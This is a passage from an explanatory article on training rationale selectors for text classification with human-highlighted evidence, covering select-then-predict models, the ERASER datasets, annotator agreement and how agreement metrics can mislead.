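# Training Rationale Selectors on Human-Highlighted Evidence

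## What a rationale selector is and what it means to supervise one

A rationale selector is a model that picks out part of a text, called the rationale, so that a second model, the predictor, can classify the text from that part alone. Researchers build such pairs because an ordinary neural classifier takes in a whole document and returns a label without showing what it based the label on. If a classifier produces a diagnosis from a long clinical note, a doctor has to reread the note to check it, unless the system also shows her the sentence the diagnosis is based on.

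A rationale here consists only of words or sentences that the selector copies from the input, unlike the explanations that other systems generate as free text. Supervising a selector means training it on passages that people have marked as evidence, so that it learns to select similar passages.

### From input to label

*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a one-line film review, "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." The task is to label the review positive or negative, and the correct label is negative. A select-then-predict system, as described in *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021), gets from the review to the label in four steps.

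1. The selector reads all six words and gives each one a score.
2. From the scores it derives a hard mask $z$, a vector with one entry per word, where one means keep and zero means drop.
3. The system multiplies each word's vector representation by its mask entry, which blanks out every dropped word. If $x$ is the input, the masked input is $z \odot x$, where $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication.
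4. The predictor receives the masked input and outputs a label, $\hat{y} = \text{pred}(z \odot x)$.

Some systems keep or drop whole sentences instead of words, with one mask entry per sentence. Either way, the predictor does not directly receive the text the selector dropped. Attention weights are a softer alternative that makes some words count more than others but removes none.

Two masks for the example review show what is at stake in the second step.

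| | A | horror | movie | that | lacks | cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person would highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What a model may rely on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone justifying the negative label would point to "lacks cohesion". But horror films tend to get lower ratings than other films, so "horror" also predicts the label, and a model can learn this from enough reviews.

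The evidence for this comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label would apply, with no unnecessary changes. Linear classifiers, which add up one weight per word, gave "horror" a high weight towards negative, even though the workers never changed that word when they reversed a review. A linear support vector machine trained on 1,700 original reviews classified 80.0% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51.0% of the rewritten ones, which is about chance. The accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. The reliance on "horror" is therefore well documented for simple models, while for stronger ones it is possible and needs to be checked.

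The unedited text also carried some information about the label, though the editors had no reason to act on it. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted every edited passage from the training reviews, the support vector machine still classified 57.8% of intact test reviews correctly, while BERT did no better than chance.

Pruthi and colleagues use the example to distinguish two things people ask of a rationale, explanation and evidence. An explanation is specific to a model. If the model classified the review by the word "horror", then "horror" is the right explanation, however odd it looks. Evidence is specific to the task and consists of whatever lets a user verify the label quickly, so "lacks cohesion" is good evidence regardless of which model produced the label. Human highlights can therefore serve as a reference for evidence, but no such reference exists for explanations of a model.

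### Two training signals

The first signal is the class label, which applies to the whole review and doesn't indicate where the evidence is. A predictor that outputs "negative" based on "horror" alone gets the same credit as one that bases it on "lacks cohesion".

Label-only training has to add something to this, because otherwise the selector could keep the entire text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, added two penalties to the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$:

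$$\text{cost} = \mathcal{L}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first penalty counts the words kept. The second counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties, and Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$ in their experiments on selecting rationales from beer reviews.

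With that setting, "lacks cohesion" has two kept words and one switch, for a penalty of $4\lambda_1$. "Horror" has one kept word and two switches, for a penalty of $5\lambda_1$. The human choice has the lower penalty only because it comes at the end of the sentence. In the middle, it would have a second switch and a penalty of $6\lambda_1$, which is higher than the penalty for "horror". The penalties control the length and contiguity of a rationale but don't measure its relevance. The same is true of the variant in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which penalizes length only once the rationale exceeds a chosen share of the text. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that without any highlights, the task of finding evidence may be fundamentally underspecified.

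The second signal is the human highlight, which for the example review is the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Highlight supervision trains the selector with a loss that compares its output with this vector word by word. Selecting "horror" then counts as a mistake, even when it leads the predictor to the correct label.

Label-only training is also difficult because each mask value is either zero or one, and ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize that discrete choice directly. Designers either sample masks and reinforce those that led to a low loss, as Lei and colleagues did, or relax the mask to allow values between zero and one. Guerreiro and Martins describe the sampling methods as brittle, with results that vary a good deal between training runs.

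A worse problem is that a selector and a predictor that train together can settle on a private code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that keeps a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones. The predictor's accuracy is then excellent, but the rationale is worthless. "Horror" has a real statistical tie to low ratings, whereas the comma signals a negative text only because the selector uses it that way, so the selector has in effect already done the classifying. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) attributes the problem to a training objective that does not directly discourage a powerful selector from choosing implausible rationales. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which selectors built on stronger, pretrained language models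 still produced poor rationales. Highlight supervision directly discourages such codes because people do not highlight commas as evidence.

### How supervision came, went and came back

Human highlights were used in text classification before rationale selectors existed. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used them to try to train better classifiers from fewer labelled examples. They argued that a label gives the learner the correct answer but doesn't show which of thousands of features were responsible for it, and that a highlight gives a hint about which ones were.

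They gave the hint to a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest margin between two classes. For each highlighted phrase, they made a contrast copy of the review with that phrase deleted and required the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. For a positive review $x$ with contrast copy $v$ and classifier weights $w$, the constraint is $w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu$, where $\mu$ is the minimum drop in score. In the horror film example, the classifier would have to score "A horror movie that" as less negative than the full sentence. The method raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% with 1,600 training reviews. One of the authors made all the highlights and the test set held only 200 reviews, but the gain was statistically significant.

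In a side experiment in the same paper, Zaidan and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with text removed. Removing the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, and keeping only those phrases lowered it further. They cut only the training reviews, so part of the loss may come from the mismatch with intact test reviews. Even so, the result is an early sign that a classifier can use a lot of text that people do not mark. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) then replaced the contrast copies with a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight.

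In this earlier work, the highlights helped the classifier, which still read the whole review and output only a label. Lei and colleagues made the rationale an output too, but did not train on highlights. They reasoned that in most practical applications nobody has marked any evidence, so the selector would have to learn from labels. They trained it on beer reviews with star ratings. They used about 1,000 other reviews, marked to show which sentences dealt with which aspect of the beer, only for testing.

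*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) brought back supervision. The input is a full article about a clinical trial, averaging about 4,200 words, and a prompt that names a treatment, a comparator and an outcome. The label is whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Doctors marked the supporting passages for more than 10,000 prompts.

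For one of their systems, a pipeline, Lehman and colleagues trained a selector to tag sentences that contain marked evidence, and then a separate predictor to read only the tagged sentences. Because the predictor's errors never feed back into the selector, the selector can't learn to signal the label to the predictor through its choice of sentences. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three labels. A perfect score is 1.

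| What the neural predictor worked from | F1 |
|---|---|
| The prompt alone, with no article | 0.472 |
| Sentences tagged by the supervised selector | 0.417 |
| The whole article, with attention weights | 0.508 |
| The evidence that doctors had marked | 0.739 |

The predictor did far better with the doctors' own evidence than with anything else, so human highlights were clearly useful. The pipeline's weak point was its selector, even though the selector agreed with the doctors quite well by one measure. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen evidence word outranks a randomly chosen other word, was 0.863, and a method that scores whole sentences can reach at most about 0.92. A good ranking can still let through many useless sentences in a very long article, which is a reason to be careful with agreement figures generally. A network given only the prompt, with no evidence, also beat the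 pipeline. As in the horror film example, it could exploit a correlation, in this case that some kinds of treatment tend to go with significant findings.

By then several groups were working on rationales with different data and different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, preprint 2019, ACL 2020) is a benchmark that put seven datasets with human highlights into one format, including the film reviews and the clinical trials. It also scored plausibility and faithfulness separately. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people, which *ERASER* approximates by the rationale's overlap with human highlights. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale shows what the predictor relied on.

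Highlight supervision acts on the first of these. Its effect on the second depends partly on how the selector and predictor are connected. Pruthi and colleagues reverse the usual order. Their classifier reads the whole review and picks a label, and then a selector trained on highlights marks evidence for that label. This system can mark "lacks cohesion" as the evidence for a label that the classifier chose because of "horror". Placing a hard mask before the predictor seems to prevent this, because the predictor never sees "horror" if the mask removes it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat explanations from hard selection as faithful by construction. But the highlight loss compares the selector's choice with a person's marks and has no term for what the predictor does with the words it receives, so training a selector to mark the words people mark may not make it show which words the predictor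 uses.

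## What human highlights record

A human highlight is the part of an input that a person, following particular instructions, marked as evidence for the correct label. It does not record how a model classified the text, because the annotator never saw a model classify it. It may not record the annotator's own reasoning either, since annotators for most highlight datasets were shown the correct label and asked which words supported it. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, warn that people are prone to error when they explain choices that others made. Someone who would have called a film review neutral can still find words that justify the label "negative". Her highlight helps a reader check that label, but it does not record how she would have judged the review herself.

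### The seven ERASER datasets

The texts in ERASER's seven datasets range from a single sentence to a full medical article. The figures below come from DeYoung and colleagues. Lengths are in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and the share highlighted is for the training data. Annotation is exhaustive if annotators marked all the supporting evidence, not just enough of it.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Text length | Unit marked | Share highlighted | Exhaustive? |
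|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 9,889 | 4,761 | Passage | 1.3% | For a subset |
| BoolQ | Yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 10,661 | 3,583 | Paragraph | 6.6% | For a subset |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | Phrase | 9.4% | For a subset |
| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia text support or refute a claim? | 110,190 | 327 | Sentence | 20.0% | More or less |
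| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about the text true? | 32,091 | 303 | Sentence | 17.4% | More or less |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a common-sense question? | 10,917 | 28 | Word | 26.6% | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 568,939 | 16 | Word | 27.3% | More or less |

The e-SNLI length is per sentence, since ERASER stores the two sentences of each example separately.

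The unit that annotators highlight makes a large practical difference. A BoolQ highlight is a paragraph of about 110 tokens, while a CoS-E highlight is about seven tokens. A selector that keeps or drops whole sentences can do well on FEVER but can't match the highlights in CoS-E, because the whole question is often one sentence.

### Highlighting rules in e-SNLI and MultiRC

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added highlights and written explanations to an existing collection of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed.

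The researchers mainly wanted the written explanations and used highlighting to prepare for them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw both sentences and the label. They highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. The label determined what they could highlight. The table combines the rules in the original paper with the fuller version in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

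| Label | Words in the premise | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one | Encouraged but optional |
| Contradiction | At least one | At least one |
| Neutral | Not allowed | At least one |

Camburu and colleagues banned premise words from neutral highlights to stress that the relation runs in one direction and stop workers from confusing the two sentences. The ban can leave the highlights incomplete as evidence. In one neutral pair, the premise mentions a child in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis is about a mother and her daughter. The written explanation is that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. The annotator could highlight "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" or "child", so a predictor that reads only the highlight gets half of each comparison. The rules also tie the position of the highlight to the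 label, so a selector can encode the label in its mask.

Camburu and colleagues also asked workers to concentrate on the non-obvious elements and to skip parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats word for word. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is almost a subset of the premise, so the repeated words are much of the evidence that it is true.

A human highlight can be good evidence for a label without explaining why a model predicted that label. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier that read only the hypothesis predicted 67% of labels correctly. It could do this because of a known flaw in the underlying data, where words such as "sleeping" tend to occur with one label. Every entailment or contradiction highlight contains at least one word from the premise, which that classifier never read, so the highlight can't correctly explain the classifier's prediction.

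Quality varies by label as well. In a sample of 1,000 written explanations, Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, partly because workers saved effort by giving only one of several arguments. They did not grade the highlights, but workers wrote their explanations from the words they had highlighted, so a partial explanation probably often goes with a partial highlight. Each training pair has only one annotator, while validation and test pairs have three, so a selector trained on e-SNLI learns from individual judgements that nobody cross-checked.

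In MultiRC, by contrast, readers must combine several sentences to answer each question. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes the dataset as about 6,000 questions on more than 800 paragraphs, from sources such as news, travel guides and primary-school science. *Knowledge Efficient Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reports an average of 2.3 evidence sentences per question, with a maximum of six.

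In ERASER's version of MultiRC, each candidate answer becomes a separate example labeled true or false, but the highlight belongs to the question, so true and false answers to the same question share the same highlighted sentences. This removes the e-SNLI problem, because the position of the highlight can't reveal whether the answer is true. It also means that MultiRC has much less variety than its size suggests. Its 32,091 examples come from only 539 texts, about 60 per text, and many repeat a highlight.

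### How well annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of words on which they make the same choice, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators each highlight 20% of the words in a text. If they chose words at random, they would both skip 64% and both mark 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75, where zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement.

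| Dataset | Mean kappa | Standard deviation | Texts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.196 | 24 | ERASER team with existing highlights |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.162 | 9,807 | Each of three annotators with their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.268 | 99 | ERASER team with existing highlights |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.135 | 96 | Each of two annotators with their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.308 | 100 | ERASER team with existing highlights |
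| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.194 | 199 | Each of three annotators with their majority |

DeYoung and colleagues call all these figures substantial or better. They have no such figure for Evidence Inference because only one doctor marked each article exhaustively.

The highest mean agreement, for FEVER, comes from the fewest texts. With 24 texts and a standard deviation of 0.196, the standard error of the mean is about 0.04, so agreement is probably high, but 24 texts are a small sample of a dataset with over 110,000 claims. Agreement on CoS-E varies widely, with a standard deviation half the mean. People mark nearly the same words on some questions and hardly overlap on others.

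Comparing an annotator with a majority is more of a problem, because the annotator's own marks help form that majority. Three people who each highlighted a random quarter of the words would reach a kappa of about 0.43 with their joint majority. The e-SNLI figure of 0.743 is well above that, but it isn't comparable with the FEVER figure, which measures agreement between new highlights and separate existing ones. For Movie Reviews, each annotator marked 98.9% of the majority's words, as one would expect if a word needed both votes to count. Only 69.3% of each annotator's words belonged to the majority, so on average, one annotator left unmarked nearly a third of what the other highlighted.

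*LiTEx* (2025) reports an independent check of the highlights in e-SNLI. Two new annotators read 201 sentence pairs with their labels and written explanations, and highlighted the words that supported each explanation. Their overlap with each other, measured as the words both marked divided by the words either marked, was 0.889. Their overlap with the original highlights was only 0.659 and 0.712. Everyone had the same argument in mind, so most of the difference probably lies in which words people choose to represent it. Annotators on one project can agree closely on that choice and still differ from an earlier team.

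### Enough evidence and all the evidence

Annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so they may highlight only three of ten damning remarks in a film review. When DeYoung and colleagues hired new annotators to mark all the evidence, the share of highlighted text in the validation data rose from 7.45% to 19.10% for film reviews and from 1.38% to 4.47% for clinical trials. In the clinical trials, the number of marked passages per prompt rose from about 1.3 to 5. The exhaustive samples are small, with 50 reviews and 101 prompts, and different people marked them, but these factors alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

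A selector that makes no mistakes can still get a mediocre score against an ordinary highlight. Suppose it selects exactly the 19.10% of a review that counts as evidence, and the highlight covers 7.45% of the review, all of it inside the selection. The selector then has a recall of 100%, a precision of about 39% and an F1 of about 0.56.

The effect on training can be worse than the effect on evaluation. A word-by-word loss trains the selector to drop unmarked text, even when that text is valid evidence. Suppose a review contains several equally good phrases and nothing in the text indicates which ones the annotator marked. The selector then minimizes a standard cross-entropy loss by giving each phrase a probability equal to the rate at which annotators mark such phrases, in this case about 0.39. With a cut-off of 0.5 for keeping a word, it would select none of them. Real annotators are less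 random. They may prefer early or vivid remarks, and a selector can learn these preferences, which reflect the annotators' habits rather than what supports the label.

It is unclear which datasets are exhaustive. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER as more or less exhaustive by default. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expect it to be non-exhaustive, because each FEVER highlight is one continuous passage and may miss evidence elsewhere. They describe MultiRC as exhaustive in one place and non-exhaustive in another. Both papers count e-SNLI as exhaustive, but Camburu and colleagues only encouraged workers to give every reason for neutral and contradiction labels, and accepted explanations that gave one. Low precision on these datasets can therefore mean that a selector chose badly or that an annotator left valid evidence unhighlighted.

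### Whether models can classify from highlights alone

If a highlight contains enough evidence for a person, a model might be able to classify from it too. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets, four of them from ERASER (Movie Reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI). The other two were WikiAttack, in which people marked personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and SST, which contains short film-review excerpts. For SST, the researchers derived highlights from sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

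They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on full texts and measured its accuracy on both full texts and highlights alone. They also trained a version on highlights alone to accustom it to short, broken input. In four of the six datasets, at least one of the highlight-only set-ups was more accurate than the ordinary model with the full text. Highlights worked well for FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews and poorly for SST and WikiAttack. On e-SNLI, the ordinary model lost a good deal of accuracy when given only the highlights, and training on highlights significantly reduced the loss. Unfamiliar input was therefore part of the difficulty, as it may have been when Zaidan and colleagues cut their training reviews.

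Carton and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a selector that perfectly imitated people could make classifiers more accurate. But that is an upper limit, because annotators, unlike a selector, usually knew the label when they chose the words. This matters less for MultiRC, where true and false answers share a highlight.

The highlights did less well on *ERASER*'s two faithfulness scores, which measure how far the predicted class's probability falls when only the highlight is kept (sufficiency) or when the highlight is removed (comprehensiveness). In five of the six datasets, highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are simpler and less accurate. In one FEVER example, the annotator left out context that the model needed. The claim is that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997. The annotator highlighted the sentence with the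 release date, which refers to the album only as "it", but not the preceding sentence with its title. Someone reading the whole page can tell which album "it" is, but the model's confidence fell sharply when it was given only the highlight.

The scores can also mislead because a model may favour one class whatever it reads. A WikiAttack comment that attacks nobody has an empty highlight. The model also predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so the empty highlight looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference $N$, the fall in probability when the model receives no text at all. If $d_{\text{only}}$ is the fall when only the highlight is kept and $d_{\text{without}}$ is the fall when it is removed, their normalised scores reduce to

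$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{only}}}{N}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{d_{\text{without}}}{N}$$

with both limited to the range from zero to one, and higher values better for both. For an empty highlight, $d_{\text{only}}$ equals $N$, so the normalised sufficiency is zero, as it should be. For a model whose confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.7 on the highlight and 0.5 on nothing, it is 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

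After this correction, a large difference in comprehensiveness between the two FEVER classes mostly disappeared, so it had come from the model's bias. Similar differences in Movie Reviews and MultiRC remained. Even normalised scores kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so they partly measure the model's state as well as the highlight's quality.

A single score also can't distinguish a concise highlight from a padded one. Carton and colleagues therefore deleted random words from each highlight, in steps of 5%, and recalculated both scores at each step to draw what they call fidelity curves. Each deleted word moves to the rest of the text, so the model no longer sees it when given only the highlight but does when given everything else.

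| Highlighted words | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant (any one would do) | Slowly | Fast |
| Irrelevant | Slowly | Slowly |
| Dependent (they only work together) | Fast | Slowly |
| Few, and each informative | Fast | Fast |

If a highlight consists of "boring", "clumsy" and "dull", removing "dull" hardly changes a model's prediction from the highlight, because the other two words remain. But "dull" is now in the rest of the review, where it is enough to reveal the label, so comprehensiveness falls fast. An irrelevant word such as "the" makes no difference in the highlight or in the rest of the review. The words in "lacks cohesion" depend on each other, because "cohesion" alone does not suggest a bad film.

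Carton and colleagues found mostly redundant highlights in Movie Reviews, SST and WikiAttack, and mostly dependent ones in e-SNLI and MultiRC. In FEVER, both curves fell fast. They attribute this to irrelevant words, but by their own scheme it indicates short, informative highlights. Whether highlights are redundant or dependent matters for supervision because a word-by-word loss penalizes every missed word equally. A selector that misses one of several insults in a film review still gives the predictor almost all the useful evidence, while one that misses half of a comparison in e-SNLI may give it none.

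### How instructions change highlights

Chiang and Lee (2022) varied the annotation process in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. They used 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 (a version of SST) and 100 questions from CoS-E, all with clear labels. Three workers highlighted each item with the correct label in view.

Chiang and Lee first looked at which workers do the highlighting. Mechanical Turk reports how often earlier clients approved a worker's output, and many researchers filter workers by this rate. Among workers with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions had no highlighted words, although the instructions said that Chiang and Lee would reject such submissions. Above 95%, the figure was 1.7%. But at every approval level some workers marked only the first word or picked words apparently at random, and the platform's "Master" qualification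 did not exclude them. Chiang and Lee eventually chose reliable workers by hand.

They then gave these workers seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague and asked for words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added sample highlights, either of single words or of longer phrases. The last was precise and asked workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. The table shows the average share of the text that workers highlighted and the share of highlighted words that were stop words such as "the" and "is".

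| Instruction | SST-2: text highlighted | SST-2: stop words | CoS-E: text highlighted | CoS-E: stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four vague versions (range) | 29–38% | 17–27% | 30–43% | 17–24% |
| Samples with single words | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Samples with longer phrases | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |
| Mark words whose removal matters | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

On SST-2, highlights were more than twice as long with the long samples as with the removal instruction, though the texts and labels were the same. The removal instruction also produced the best agreement between workers, while sample highlights did not improve agreement. Most of these agreement patterns did not appear on CoS-E, where workers agreed fairly well under any instruction. Chiang and Lee suggest that common sense varies less between people than taste in films does.

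The choice of instruction also changed how plausible a model's explanations appeared. Chiang and Lee used several standard methods to score how much each word contributed to a BERT classifier's output on SST-2, then compared the top words with the human highlights. For integrated gradients, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 depending on the instruction, even though the classifier and its word scores stayed the same. For the plain gradient method, it ranged only from 0.39 to 0.42. Agreement therefore depends partly on the wording of the annotation guidelines, which are often hard to find. Chiang and Lee found no detailed instructions for the highlights that the ERASER team collected for Movie Reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, and no worker qualifications for the other four datasets.

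### When annotators see different evidence

Annotators can still highlight different words when their instructions are precise. The annotators of *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, had to mark the smallest pieces of text that convey a moral sentiment. In the Portuguese portion, the words that two annotators both marked made up only 55% to 63% of the words that either marked. The other languages had one annotator each, so there is no agreement figure for them.

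Some of the variation may reflect annotators' demographics. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited annotators in six groups, defined by two age bands and three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and White). Unlike most dataset builders, they let annotators choose the label before highlighting the evidence for it. To separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about labels, they compared highlights only where all six groups had chosen the same label, which left between 152 and 209 texts in each of three datasets. The groups' highlights still differed. On the two sentiment tasks, young Black annotators' highlights overlapped least with those of the other groups, while White annotators' highlights were on average closer to everyone else's.

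One CoS-E question asks where people would stand in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that people who agree on the answer may base it on "people standing", on "a line outside" or on both. Their evidence for group effects is limited because each text had one annotator per group and each annotator handled about ten texts, which makes individual habits hard to separate from group differences. They also excluded people whose stated ethnicity did not match their recruitment record, which affected many Latino participants who also identified as White.

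They then used an attribution method to estimate which words most influenced each of 16 language models, and checked whose highlights those words matched best. On the sentiment tasks, the models mostly matched older annotators better. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054 in F1, against an average score of 0.29, so the choice of annotators can change an agreement score by almost a fifth.

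When several annotators highlight the same text, a developer has to combine their highlights into one training target. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this on two hate-speech datasets. A majority vote keeps the words that most annotators marked, a union keeps every word that anyone marked, and a soft target weights each word by how many annotators marked it. If one of three annotators marked a word, the selector learns to drop it under a majority vote, keep it under a union, and give it a value of one third under a simple soft target. Such words are common. On HateXplain, which contains English social media posts, Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa, that can handle more than two annotators) was 0.49 for highlights and 0.42 for labels. On HateBRXplain, where two experts annotated Portuguese comments,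 it was 0.62 for highlights and 0.75 for labels.

People who disagree on the label can also agree on the evidence. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain posts that some annotators called hate speech and others merely offensive. Pairs of annotators who chose different labels shared 58.6% of their combined highlighted words on average, compared with 56.8% for pairs who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Some pairs who chose different labels highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues attribute this to different thresholds for what counts as hate, although with three annotators per post they can't rule out carelessness in individual cases. A selector trained on these highlights could learn which words people look at in such posts, but not each person's threshold for calling them hate speech.

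## How closely selectors trained only on labels agree with human highlights

When a selector is trained only on class labels, any agreement with human highlights has to come from the task itself. Agreement is well above chance on some datasets, but on others the selector matches the highlights little better than randomly chosen sentences would, and less closely than the whole text would.

### Measuring agreement

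If a person highlights "lacks cohesion" in the review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", and a selector keeps "movie that lacks", the two choices share only the word "lacks".

Token precision is the share of the selector's words that the person also marked, here one of three. Token recall is the share of the person's words that the selector kept, here one of two. Token F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a number that is high only if both are high:

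$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}} = 0.4$$

Intersection-over-union (IOU) divides the number of words that both the person and the selector chose by the number that either chose. Between them, they chose four different words, and "lacks" is the only one both chose, so the IOU is 1/4, or 0.25.

Researchers usually report IOU F1, which counts each overlap as a hit or a miss. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected span (an unbroken run of words) as a hit if its IOU with any highlighted span is more than 0.5, then calculate an F1 score from the hits. By this rule, "movie that lacks" is a miss and its IOU F1 is zero. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) lowered the threshold to 0.1, which makes the same selection a hit with an IOU F1 of one.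 IOU F1 scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same threshold.

When a model scores each word but doesn't select any, researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). They lower a cut-off through the scores and calculate precision and recall at each step. Suppose a person highlighted "lacks" and "cohesion", and a model ranks "lacks" first, "horror" second and "cohesion" third. With only "lacks" above the cut-off, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. Adding "horror" lowers precision to 0.5, and adding "cohesion" raises precision to 0.67 and recall to 1. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is about 0.79.

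### How the scores can mislead

A selector that keeps the entire review has selected nothing, yet it gets a token F1 of 0.5 and an IOU of 0.33, both higher than the scores for "movie that lacks". In general, if people highlight a share $h$ of a text and a selector keeps a random share $s$, its expected precision is $h$ and its expected recall is $s$, so

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2hs}{h+s}$$

For a selector that keeps everything, $s$ is 1. If people highlighted 17% of the text, it would score about 0.29.

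Agreement also depends on the unit of selection. If the person had highlighted the whole sentence and the selector had kept only "lacks cohesion", precision would be 1 but recall 1/3, for a token F1 of 0.5. Guerreiro and Martins expected low agreement from methods that pick individual words in beer and hotel reviews, because the highlights there are whole sentences. Word overlap and span overlap can also differ greatly. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the selector of Lei and colleagues on film reviews without highlights, it kept many highlighted words (token F1 of 0.322), but hardly any of its spans lined up with a highlighted phrase (IOU F1 of 0.012).

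Many papers give the selector a fixed length budget, which limits its score. A selector that may keep 10% of a text can't exceed an F1 of 0.67 if the highlight covers 20%, even if every word it keeps is highlighted. The budget often comes from the human highlights, so a selector whose training loss uses only labels still gets information from people about how much to select. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, for example, sets the budget to the average length of the human highlights, rounded to the nearest ten percent.

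AUPRC is also hard to interpret because chance performance varies widely between datasets. DeYoung and colleagues gave random scores to words and obtained an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. The attention weights of a classifier trained on labels reached 0.606 on CoS-E, only 0.012 above the random score. On Movie Reviews, they reached 0.417, a real improvement on the random score of 0.259.

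Ties can also inflate AUPRC. If a model gives every word the same score, the curve has only two points: a precision of 1 at zero recall, by convention, and a precision equal to the highlighted share of the text, $h$, at full recall. The area under the line between them is $(1+h)/2$. People highlighted about 1.3% of the text in Evidence Inference, so such a model would get 0.507. DeYoung and colleagues report 0.506 for attention weights on that dataset. They interpret the AUPRC results as a sign that attention agrees with people better than other scoring methods do, but nearly uniform weights could have produced the same score on Evidence Inference. They could also explain the attention score of 0.525 on BoolQ.

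Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, recommend comparing faithfulness scores with a random baseline, because random choices sometimes did as well as established methods on unfamiliar kinds of text. Agreement scores need a random baseline for the same reason.

### A selector based on the information bottleneck

Paranjape and colleagues wanted precise control over how much text a selector keeps. Their selector keeps or drops whole sentences. They derived its training loss from the information bottleneck principle, under which the rationale should carry as little information as possible about the text and as much as possible about the label.

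Neither quantity can be calculated directly for a large neural network, so Paranjape and colleagues minimize a substitute:

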